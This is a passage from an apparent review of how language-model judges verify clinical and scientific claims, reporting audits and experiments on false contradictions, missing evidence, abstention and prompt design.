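| True error | 284 | 234 |
| Verifier error | 235 | 113 |
| Other source | 50 | 21 |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

If a claim counted as contradicted only when both models refuted it, 234 of the 383 contradicted claims would be true errors, a precision of about 61%. This rule would remove more than half of the unwarranted refutations but miss 50 of the 284 true errors.

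The published figures don't suggest that GPT-5.4 would do much better without the small verifier. GPT-5.4 refuted 11 of the 300 supported claims, which would correspond to about 520 of all 14,274 accepted claims. An internist reviewed the 11 and found only three wrong. Adding the projected refutations to the 383 gives GPT-5.4 a precision of about 42%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on 11 claims, and the uncertainty about those alone gives a range of 31% to 58%. GPT-5.4 was also judging claims from its own answers, which may have affected its verdicts.

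### Errors among the accepted claims

The internist reviewed the 11 claims as part of a set of 100 accepted claims, without seeing either model's verdict. The other 89 were a random sample of the claims that both models accepted, and two of them were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their size gives an error rate of 3.2% among accepted claims, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

All five errors were small. Two answers put the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another gave a blood pressure target that left out 130 mmHg, which the guideline includes. One overstated the grade of a recommendation, and the last described exercise as low-risk for too broad a group of patients.

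An error rate of 3.2% across 14,274 claims amounts to about 450 missed errors, compared with 284 that GPT-4.1-mini caught. On this estimate, the model's recall is about 39%, with an interval of 23% to 75%.

The missed errors also affect the study's main result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only claims that GPT-4.1-mini still refuted after the last round of correction. If GPT-4.1-mini accepted a wrong threshold, the answer would count as free of errors, so the true share is probably higher.

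### Correct claims rewritten into wrong ones

When the system sent a refuted claim back for rewriting, it gave GPT-5.4 the one-sentence reason from GPT-4.1-mini and an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. If the reason was wrong, following the instruction could introduce an error into a correct claim.

This happened to 15 of the 75 distinct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted. GPT-5.4 weakened another 17 until GPT-4.1-mini stopped refuting them, which is safer but makes the answer less informative. Of the rest, 18 were still correct after rewriting, 12 were unchanged, and 13 remained unresolved or had outcomes that varied between runs.

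Correction fixed 38 of the 59 true errors, but for every five errors it fixed, it turned about two correct claims into wrong ones. After up to three rounds of correction, GPT-4.1-mini still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 49 were wrong and 27 were correct. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%.

Requiring both models to refute a claim before rewriting it would have prevented some of the harmful rewrites. Those rewrites followed from 44 refutations, and GPT-5.4 disagreed with 20 of the 44.

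Correction ended with no refuted claims left in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the setup, but those answers could still be wrong. The rewriting may have removed the error, but it may instead have made the claim too vague to refute, or GPT-4.1-mini may have missed the error the next time.

### The labels behind the precision figure

The precision figure depends on the audit's own labels, and one internist did all the clinical review. The internist checked the 62 distinct claims provisionally classed as true errors, confirmed 59 and moved three to "other source". The paper describes no similar check of the claims classed as verifier errors. Checking only the apparent true errors can lower the precision estimate but cannot raise it.

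Masimov and colleagues propose rechecking the 113 verifier errors that GPT-5.4 also refuted. If every one turned out to be a real contradiction, GPT-4.1-mini's precision would rise from 47% to 66%. But both models may have made the same mistake, since they come from the same company and saw the same passages.

Human reviewers sometimes miss what a model correctly finds. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a model read hospital notes to find patients who lived in care homes. At one hospital system, 35 of the model's apparent false positives turned out to be the reviewers' mistakes.

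Judges can achieve much higher precision than they did in the cardiology study. In *One note in three* (2026), models searched for errors in visit notes that AI scribes had drafted for clinicians, and a panel of models had to confirm each finding. Human reviewers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. Both samples are small, and the 95% interval for precision in the first is 77% to 99%. The study also covered errors other than contradictions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in precision comes from the panel.

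### GPT-5 on symptoms and on paraphrases

Audits of verdicts other than contradiction can show whether judges have a general tendency to find a definite relation where the text leaves it open. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested whether a model trained on patients' notes would reveal sensitive diagnoses, such as depression or HIV, in the text it generated. GPT-5 judged whether each generated note disclosed the diagnosis.

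One of the researchers labelled 300 of these notes without seeing GPT-5's labels. The researcher and GPT-5 agreed on 85% of the notes (kappa 0.72). GPT-5 missed no disclosures, but 19 of its 51 positive labels were wrong, and 15 of those 19 rested only on symptoms. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore reviewed every positive label that rested only on symptoms. They overturned 890 of 1,084 labels on generated notes (82%) and 118 of 186 labels on real patients' records (63%).

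Poor sleep and low mood, for example, neither establish depression nor rule it out, so a note that mentions only these symptoms should get a neutral label. GPT-5 treated such evidence as enough for a positive label, which is closer to a false entailment than to a false contradiction. But it was following its prompt, which defined symptoms attributed to the patient as positive evidence and ruled out "ambiguous" as a default for uncertainty. The 82% therefore mostly measures the gap between the prompt and the reviewers' stricter standard, and is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would label the same notes under a stricter prompt.

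The care-home study found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Of the 21 false positives at another hospital system, three came from notes recording that the patient needed help with daily activities, with no mention of a care home. Six more involved independent living or retirement facilities.

GPT-5 made the opposite kind of error in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images. The judge decided whether a model's answer meant the same as the reference answer. Byun and colleagues compared GPT-5 with two smaller Qwen models on 500 answers, 125 of which an expert labelled. GPT-5 rejected 34 of the 77 answers that the expert considered acceptable, including "no disease" when the reference answer was "none".

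The expert's sample included all 55 answers on which the judges disagreed and all 35 that they all accepted, but only 35 of the 410 that they all rejected. In the sample, 46 of GPT-5's 80 rejections (58%) were correct. Across all 500 answers, the figure was probably 90% or more, because the expert agreed with nearly all of the unanimous rejections in the sample. An audit that oversamples disagreements can make a judge's precision look much worse than it is in normal use. GPT-5 also rejected 44% of the acceptable answers, a figure that is less affected because the sample included every answer that any of the judges accepted.

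The prompt asked only whether the two answers were equivalent, so a "no" did not necessarily mean that they contradicted each other. GPT-5 was strict, but not all three judges were. The larger Qwen model rejected only three of the 77 acceptable answers, but it accepted 12 of the 48 unacceptable ones, while GPT-5 accepted two.

GPT-5 thus answered yes too often about symptoms and no too often about paraphrases, while the Llama judge in VeriFact tended to answer "Not Supported". Evaluators can't assume that a judge will have the same bias on a new task, so they have to audit it with the prompt and labels they will use.

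## Experiments on missing evidence

An audit measures how frequently a judge is wrong, but often can't show whether the errors came from treating missing information as false. Experiments can isolate this cause. Researchers keep the question fixed and either remove evidence or change the rule for handling missing facts, so they know in advance whether the verdict should change.

### Changing the rule for missing facts

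ClosureBench, the test by Belardinelli and colleagues that compares open, closed and locally closed readings, consists of 320 short scenarios. Each has a few facts and rules, and a statement to be judged true, false or unknown. In one scenario, a software service has passed its tests, and the rule is that a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The facts don't mention approval, so the statement that the service may go live is unknown under the open reading and false under the closed reading. Under the locally closed reading, it is false only if the prompt lists permission to go live among the kinds of fact for which the record is complete.

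Each scenario appears under all three rules, which makes 960 instances. In 192 scenarios the correct answer depends on the rule. The other 128 are controls, in which the stated facts settle the question under every rule. Because of the controls, a model that ignored the rule and answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would score 70% overall without getting any of the 192 scenarios right under all three rules.

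The table shows error rates averaged over three runs. The two middle columns cover missing facts under the locally closed rule, and the last column covers the 192 scenarios.

| Model | All 960 instances | Should be "false" | Should be "unknown" | Wrong under at least one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 95% | 48% | 82% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10% | 50% | 0% | 31% |
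| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 4% | 43% | 0% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |

Belardinelli and colleagues give only ranges for the fully open and fully closed rules, with error rates of up to 13% under the open rule and up to 31% under the closed one.

Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium made no errors when the correct answer was "unknown", but they often answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "false". They did so even though the prompt explicitly stated that if the list of facts of some kind is complete, any unlisted fact of that kind is false, even without an explicit denial. This mistake accounts for about 41 of 42 errors per run for Mistral Medium. A judge that made the same mistake would miss real contradictions. For example, if a hospital had declared a patient's allergy list complete, the judge would label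 a claim of an unlisted allergy unverifiable instead of contradicted.

The habit also affected decisions. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, all but Llama 4 Maverick asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where they should have denied the request because a fact was missing.

Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and that a language model can follow such rules. However, the test is very different from judging medical answers. Its sentences come from templates, and only one of its eight domains involves a hospital, specifically access rights there. Belardinelli and colleagues also did not test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

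### Complete and incomplete lists

Clinical documents rarely come with a rule for interpreting missing facts, so a judge usually has to infer whether a document is complete. Suppose a list of a patient's medicines doesn't include warfarin, a blood thinner, and the question is whether the patient takes it. The answer is no if the list covers everything the patient currently takes, but unknown if it covers only the medicines discussed at the last visit. A complete list of the medicines given during a hospital stay last March would also leave the answer unknown, because it covers the wrong period.

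Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested inferences from missing evidence, using lists of contraindications, academic records and other sources. When the evidence doesn't mention the item in question, they treat "no" as justified only if the evidence is complete for its scope and that scope covers everything the question asks about. They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples, with the same question and the same listed facts in both examples of a pair. In one example, the list justified a "no". In the other, it was incomplete or covered the wrong scope, so the answer was "unknown".

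The experiments tested three small models with several prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model answered "no" when it should have answered "unknown", and the second is how often it made the opposite mistake.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
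| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule and a second look | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Without the rule, all three models made the closed-world mistake more often than the opposite one. Some of these errors may be due to unclear labels, because the prompt did not define "certified negative" or "unknown".

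Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt is similar to K-QA's instruction to answer "False" when there isn't enough evidence of a contradiction. The "unknown" instruction halved one of Qwen's two types of error and more than doubled the other. Having the models take a second look made Qwen more cautious and Gemma less cautious. Reasoning step by step helped more, though it barely changed how often Qwen and Haiku wrongly answered "no".

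The hardest pairs differed only in the name of the source, such as a list of conference papers that came from either a "master index" or a "highlights digest". Across the first three prompts in the table and a fourth that asked what the evidence covered, the models were right about complete sources 82% to 100% of the time, but about partial ones only 0% to 28% of the time. A medical judge with this weakness might treat a visit summary as the whole chart. However, the researchers decided which sources counted as complete, and didn't test whether human readers would agree that an "update bulletin", for example, is incomplete.

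### Facts deleted from clinical notes

In these tests the model was told which fact to look for, but a judge that reviews a whole note often has to detect without being told that something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study to *One note in three*. They used the kind of notes that AI scribes write from consultation transcripts.

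The researchers audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript, so they could not treat existing notes as complete. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the note, and then deleted one fact from the repaired version.

Deleting a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. A panel of models checked each deletion and accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the rejected attempts had left the fact in the note or made the note read unnaturally. The benchmark, including pairs from an earlier build, has 298 notes with a deletion and 202 with an added or altered fact, each paired with an intact version.

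Fox and colleagues then tried eight simple judges, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Ties counted as half, so chance was 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on deletions.

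In practice, a judge is given only one version of the note. The two judges that flagged the most deletions caught 40% to 42% of them, but they also flagged 32% of the intact notes. The design with the best paired score on deletions caught 8.3% of them and flagged 6.5% of the intact notes. These judges were all GPT models and could not reason before answering. A Gemini model using the same prompt as the third judge did better, catching about 20% of deletions and flagging 1% to 4% of intact notes, but it also reasoned before answering.

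Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to check. To test this, they had one model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then had a judge look for each fact in the note. The system flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was absent. It caught 24.6% of the deletions and flagged 2.7% of the intact notes. A prompt that told the model to do the same work in one call, with room to reason, caught 36.9% of the deletions and flagged 6.2% of the intact notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

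A further comparison, on a smaller set of notes, suggests that the separate verdicts mattered more than the list. A judge that gave one overall score reached 0.57 on the paired measure. Its score rose to 0.63 when it was given the list of facts, and to 0.67 when it could reason but had no list. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised the score to 0.79. K-QA's judge also checks one statement at a time, so these results suggest that its coverage score finds omissions better than a general request to review the answer would.

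In 57 of the 293 deletions used for the main results, the note still stated the deleted fact in full elsewhere. The fact-by-fact system flagged none of these, which is correct under the three-label scheme because the note still entails the fact. Fox and colleagues count them as misses because the remaining mention is usually under a different heading, where a reader may not look for it. Without these 57 cases, the system's detection rate rises to about 31%.

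One author, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact system and the best of the eight simple judges disagreed. The physician did not know which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact system every time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the physician helped design the study and the authors sell evaluation tools. The physician also regraded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag. All ten mattered clinically, but the physician called only one critical at first, and six after a second, unblinded review.

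The system was much less precise on real notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found no errors. The audit probably missed some omissions, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower. Still, an evaluator could not rely on the 2.7% rate from the constructed notes.

### Too many "not enough evidence" verdicts

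Judges can also withhold a verdict too often when the evidence is present. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small models on 2,035 scientific claims, each paired with the five most relevant sentences from one source. The correct label was "Support" for 858 claims, "Contradict" for 152 and "Not Enough Evidence" for 1,025.

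| Error | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Support" claims found, out of 858 | 63% | 74% | 82% |
| "Contradict" claims found, out of 152 | 80% | 39% | 27% |
| "Not Enough Evidence" claims labelled "Support", out of 1,025 | 35 | 65 | 179 |

Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of the supported claims, or 34%. Llama did so for 24% of the supported claims and 40% of the contradicted ones. Mistral tended instead to find support that wasn't there, and labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported.

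False contradictions were less common. The published precision and recall imply about 36 for Qwen3, 20 for Llama and 70 for Mistral, which is 1% to 4% of the claims that were not contradictions. Even so, about 63% of Mistral's contradiction verdicts were wrong.

Some of the caution may have been justified, because "Not Enough Evidence" can be the right answer when the search misses the relevant sentence. In a separate test on SciFact, one of the two datasets in the study, the search missed all of the annotated evidence for 6% of claims. All of the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all of the "Not Enough Evidence" claims came from CliniFact, so differences between the labels may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

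By leaving out SciFact's own claims without evidence, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues avoided a flaw that Kumar describes in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026). In the usual setup, models receive only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. A "not enough information" claim has no such sentences, so its evidence field is empty. In Kumar's training set, the field was empty for all 243 of these claims and for none of the other 765. A model can therefore learn to check whether the field is empty instead of whether the evidence is sufficient.

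All four models that Kumar trained on SciFact got a perfect score on the "not enough information" label. They did badly on HealthVer, another collection of health claims, where the label means that there is evidence but it is inconclusive. One of them, BioLinkBERT, recognised only one of 727 such claims, labelling 647 as supported and 79 as refuted. Training on HealthVer and testing on SciFact worked much better.

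GPT-4o, which had no such training, sometimes answered from its own knowledge when the evidence field was empty. For example, it labelled "Statins increase blood cholesterol" as refuted, which is consistent with medical knowledge, even though it had been given no evidence against the claim.

GPT-5 was much more cautious. It correctly labelled 95.5% of SciFact's "not enough information" claims but only 8.8% of HealthVer's supported claims. Kumar suggests that training made GPT-5 overcautious, but did not test this. The prompt did not define the labels, so GPT-5 may instead have applied a stricter standard of support than HealthVer's annotators did.

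Kumar's scoring may also have made models look more cautious than they were. If the software could not recognise a reply, Kumar counted it as "not enough information". If 5% of a model's replies are unreadable, whatever the correct label, the model gets credit for up to 5% of the "not enough information" claims without having judged them, and some of its contradiction verdicts, right or wrong, are not counted. Kumar doesn't report how many replies this affected. Belardinelli and colleagues counted unreadable replies as errors, and Min and colleagues did the same after one retry, so their scoring favoured no label.

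### When judges decline to answer

Even with the evidence present, a judge may not know enough to assess it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and models an "abstain" label for such cases. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 German medical questions with five model-written answers each. Ten physicians shared the work of rating the answers as correct or incorrect, and nine models rated all of them.

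The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of those, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The other two models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers. They agreed least with the physicians, and neither abstained much more on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

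A low abstention rate is not necessarily a fault. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for a typical physician measured against the others. But these figures exclude answers on which the rater being compared abstained, so they don't show whether a model's verdict is reliable on answers a physician would decline to judge.

"Abstain" also differed from "not enough evidence" because it applied when the rater lacked the expertise to judge. Philipp and colleagues told raters to mark an answer incorrect if it was too vague to establish whether it was correct. A model that rarely abstained on these questions might still often use a neutral label when comparing two texts.

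### What determines the direction of the error

Both the model and the rule affect whether a judge overuses "false" or "unknown". Qwen3 and Mistral erred in opposite directions when given the same claims, sentences and prompt, so that difference came from the models. But a model may not have the same bias on every task.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, never treated a missing fact as false in the main ClosureBench test when it should have treated it as unknown. In another version of the test, Belardinelli and colleagues split the facts between a complete source and an incomplete one. The model then treated facts missing from the incomplete source as false in 30% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in only 5%.

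Qwen3.5-9B's errors also changed direction in a test that Min and colleagues based on real drug labels. One question was whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contained the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model saw the whole section, one subsection or the label's summary, none of which contained the phrase. The right answer was "no" for the whole section and "unknown" for the other two. Without the rule, Qwen was right about 25% of the whole sections and all of the subsections and summaries. It therefore said "unknown" too often, whereas with the same prompt it had said "no" too often on the constructed pairs. Gemma was right about 99% of the whole sections but 11% of the subsections. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models were right about at least 95% of both, although searching for an exact phrase is easier than most medical judging.

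A rule outside the model can have an even larger effect. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tested DeBERTa, an older type of classifier, which gave each sentence separate probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. They added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over the five sentences, weighted by relevance, to get S_ent and S_con. They then ignored the neutral probabilities and calculated

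P_con = S_con / (S_ent + S_con)

with P_ent as the remainder. If either share reached 0.52, it decided the verdict. "Not Enough Evidence" was therefore possible only when P_con was between 0.48 and 0.52. They had chosen this threshold using claims that were all supported or contradicted. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, the system called 531 contradicted and 447 supported. In 61.5% of these errors, DeBERTa had put more than 90% of the weighted probability on neutral, so the false contradictions came largely from the formula.

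The effect of the label set is less certain, because none of these studies changed it while keeping the model, texts and instructions the same.

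## Experiments that change the judge's instructions or design

An evaluator whose judge reports too many contradictions can rewrite the prompt, add a second check, train the judge or ask for a different kind of verdict. Any of these changes may reduce false contradictions just by making the judge less likely to report any contradiction, and then it will also miss more real ones. Measuring both effects requires running the judge with and without the change on the same texts and comparing its individual verdicts with clinicians' labels, which few studies have done.

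### A literal judge and one that allows inference

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, April 2026) compared two judges on transcripts of 100 medical consultations. A language model wrote a clinical note from each transcript, and the judges checked the note's claims. The literal judge had to mark a claim "hallucinated" if nobody had directly stated it in the conversation. The inference-aware judge could also accept paraphrases, drug synonyms, standard summary phrases, and diagnoses or plans that a clinician could reasonably infer.

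On average, the literal judge labeled 35.2% of claims "hallucinated", compared with 9.1% for the inference-aware judge and 10.4% for human annotators. That label covered both unsupported and contradicted claims, much like VeriFact's two negative labels when merged, so these figures are not contradiction rates.

Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into tiers by how far they depart from the transcript. In their main example, a man with burning stomach pain tells his doctor he takes Zestril for his blood pressure, and the note lists lisinopril. Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril, so the note is correct, but the literal judge flagged it because the word "lisinopril" was not in the transcript. The last column below gives the label each claim should get under the strict three-label definitions.

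| Tier | Claim | Basis in the transcript | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge | Strict label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct statement | Penicillin allergy with rash | The patient reports it | Accepts | Accepts | Entailment |
| 2a, paraphrase | Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Flags | Accepts | Entailment |
| 2b, drug synonym | Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril | Flags | Accepts | Entailment |
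| 3, inference | Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, daily ibuprofen, father's ulcers | Flags | Accepts | Neutral |
| 4, overreach | Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Flags | Flags | Neutral |
| 5, contradiction | Allergic to sulfonamides | Names only penicillin when asked about drug allergies | Flags | Flags | Neutral or contradiction |

Accepting the paraphrase and the drug synonym corrects clear mistakes. Accepting the ulcer diagnosis is more debatable. The doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers but never diagnosed one, so the diagnosis is plausible but not established by the transcript. Clinicians may want a note to include such inferences, but a judge that labels them "supported" is no longer checking whether the transcript entails the claim.

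The sample note also shows how allowing inference could hide an error. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history", which is correct only if he smoked a pack a day. A judge that accepts reasonable inferences might let this pass. Vachhani and colleagues argue that their inference-aware judge still catches real fabrications, but their two examples, the colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy, do not appear in the sample note.

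### What matching averages can prove

The inference-aware judge's average was close to the human one, but this doesn't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. Suppose that there are 1,000 claims, spread evenly over the notes. The annotators flag 104 and the judge flags 91. The published averages fit all of these possibilities:

| Claims flagged by both | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Kappa |
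|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
| 45 | 49% | 43% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 9% | About 0 |

In the last row, the judge does no better than chance. Vachhani and colleagues don't report agreement on individual claims, so their results can't show which row is closest to the truth.

Based on the averages, the literal judge would flag 352 of the 1,000 claims. The annotators flagged only 104, so the judge's precision was at most about 30%. The inference-aware judge must have missed at least 13 of those 104 claims.

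Vachhani and colleagues introduced several changes at once, so it is also unclear which one made the difference. Besides its looser criteria, the inference-aware judge had entries from medical terminologies and drug databases, checked each claim against facts from every section of the note, and followed a five-step procedure in which "hallucinated" was the last resort. A drug-synonym rule alone might have fixed the lisinopril error without making the judge more lenient about diagnoses.

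### Treating silence as insufficient evidence

A prompt can also reduce false contradictions by telling the judge to label doubtful claims neutral instead of accepting them. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used this approach outside medicine. Language models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, checked claims against Wikipedia and selected websites.

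Their prompt allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient". In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that a school opened in 1920. Evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that gives only its location and courses is insufficient.

Saeed and Razniewski write that without this rule a judge would confuse silence with refutation and report too many false claims. That is plausible, but they report no run without the rule that would measure the effect.

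GPT-4.1-nano sometimes broke the rule. A software check searched the explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict to "insufficient" when it found one, which happened for 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. The search would miss violations worded differently, and it could also discard a real contradiction whose explanation contained one of the phrases. A human annotator who could see the verdicts agreed with 27 of 33 "refuted" labels based on Wikipedia and 7 of 10 based on other websites, the lowest agreement for any of the three labels.

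A few violations could greatly change the share of claims judged refuted. In a random sample of articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labeled 1.2% of claims refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If it had labeled one in 20 of the insufficient claims refuted instead, the refuted share would have more than doubled, to about 2.7%.

Min and colleagues provide better evidence of what such rules do, because their experiments on incomplete lists included runs without a rule. Stating the rule reduced unjustified "no" answers for all three models, but two of them then gave more unjustified "unknown" answers. The LLMpedia rule may have a similar drawback, because a judge that requires an explicit conflicting statement would miss contradictions that follow from what a complete list omits.

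### Whether models use the definitions in a prompt

Rules like this one work only if the judge applies the labels as the prompt defines them. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several tasks, including e-SNLI, which adds explanations to Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs. The study scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for chance.

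| Model | No definitions | Standard definitions | Definitions tailored to each pair | Standard definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

All four models did best without definitions. But on WiCE, which involves checking claims against evidence, standard definitions raised GPT-4's score from 0.28 to 0.32 and changed the other models' scores by no more than 0.02.

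Mohammadi and colleagues also swapped the definitions, for example by giving "neutral" the definition of "contradiction". GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 with the correct pairing to an average of 0.74 across the five incorrect ones. They conclude that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt, but GPT-4 seems to have mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings. A perfect classifier that always followed the swapped definitions would average about −0.2, assuming that the answers were scored against the original labels, as the paper's worked example implies.

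Smaller changes had even less effect. With slightly incorrect definitions, such as one in which an entailed hypothesis is only "possibly" true, GPT-4 scored 0.83, the same as with correct definitions, even though the difference between possible and established separates neutral from entailment. An evaluator who changes a word or two in a prompt can't assume that the verdicts will change accordingly.

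These models are now old, and they could probably apply the standard inference labels without definitions. Definitions may help more with unfamiliar labels such as VeriFact's "Not Addressed". Newer models can also follow unusual rules closely, as Llama 4 Maverick did on ClosureBench. The study gives no scores for individual labels, so it doesn't show whether definitions made false contradictions more or less common.

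### Rechecking suspected contradictions with the source

A judge may report a false contradiction because it compares two statements without their context. Jang, Joshi and Yu described a two-step check for this problem in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026). They looked for contradictions within the reasoning that models wrote to justify their answers about patients. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, split the reasoning into claims and compared every pair.

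The judge first sees only the two claims and decides whether both could be true of the same patient during the same hospital stay. If they seem to conflict, it rereads them with the source document and the full reasoning, then labels the pair "contradiction", "compatible" or "unclear". Only pairs labeled "contradiction" count. For example, two claims may give different doses of nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, one taken daily and the other twice daily. The claims are compatible if the record lists both doses at different points in the stay.

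The recheck can remove false contradictions but can't recover missed ones, because the judge never returns to pairs it didn't flag in the first step. The judge could therefore miss a conflict that is apparent only with the source, for instance when two claims use different names for the same condition. The recheck could also withdraw real contradictions. Jang and colleagues did not report results without the recheck or how many suspected contradictions it removed, so its benefits and harms are unknown.

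They did compare the final verdicts with human labels. Two authors independently labelled 100 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 72 pairs (kappa 0.406), and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.440. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other. Jang and colleagues recommend caution in interpreting this measure.

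The instructions to annotators treat two claims as compatible if the source states both. Yet in 145 of the 1,265 contradictions that the system found, both claims were faithful to the source. Some of the 145 may therefore be false contradictions that survived the recheck, although others could come from records that contradict themselves.

### How the answer's author affects the verdict

A judge may treat different models' answers differently even when its prompt is fixed. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer the same 100 French medical questions. A physician compared each answer with a reference answer and judged 150 of the 500 equivalent, allowing for minor differences and omissions. A second physician labelled ten of the answers and agreed with the first on nine.

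The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the mistakes of two of the judges, MedGemma 27B and GPT-5.1:

| Model that wrote the answers | Average length in characters | Acceptable answers | Acceptable answers MedGemma rejected | Unacceptable answers MedGemma accepted | Acceptable answers GPT-5.1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned | 121 | 29 | 45% | 14% | 72% |
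| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned | 296 | 15 | 53% | 15% | 60% |
| Qwen 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 8% | 49% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 29% | 35% | 71% |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 24% | 33% | 74% |

MedGemma 27B was strict with the two models that wrote short answers and lenient with the three that wrote long ones, so using it to compare the models would overrate the wordier ones. GPT-5.1 was strict with all five. The two models that wrote short answers were also the two that the researchers had fine-tuned, so length may not be the only reason for MedGemma's leniency.

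Accuracy alone would not show this pattern. GPT-5.1 correctly judged 87% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers and 71% of the original Qwen model's. But the fine-tuned model gave only 15 acceptable answers, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 85% of the time.

Belmadani and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that accepted nearly everything, to be a better judge. They used 184 examples, first training it to reproduce the correct labels and then rewarding it for correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 71.4%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 70%. The training mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another:

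| Phi-3.5-mini | Unacceptable answers accepted, out of 350 | Acceptable answers rejected, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 | 3 |
| After training | 88 | 55 |

The trained judge made 122 fewer mistakes in total, which is an improvement for most purposes. However, it wrongly rejected 20 of the fine-tuned LLaMA's 29 acceptable answers, up from two before training. Belmadani and colleagues conclude that training made the judge less sensitive to which model wrote the answer, but the range of its F1 scores across the five models widened, from 43–56% before training to 44–62% afterwards.

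A rejection in this study could mean that the answer contradicted the reference, left out something essential or missed the point, so the rejection counts do not measure false contradictions. But training a judge to report contradictions less readily could similarly make it miss real ones, and evaluators would notice this only if they counted missed contradictions.

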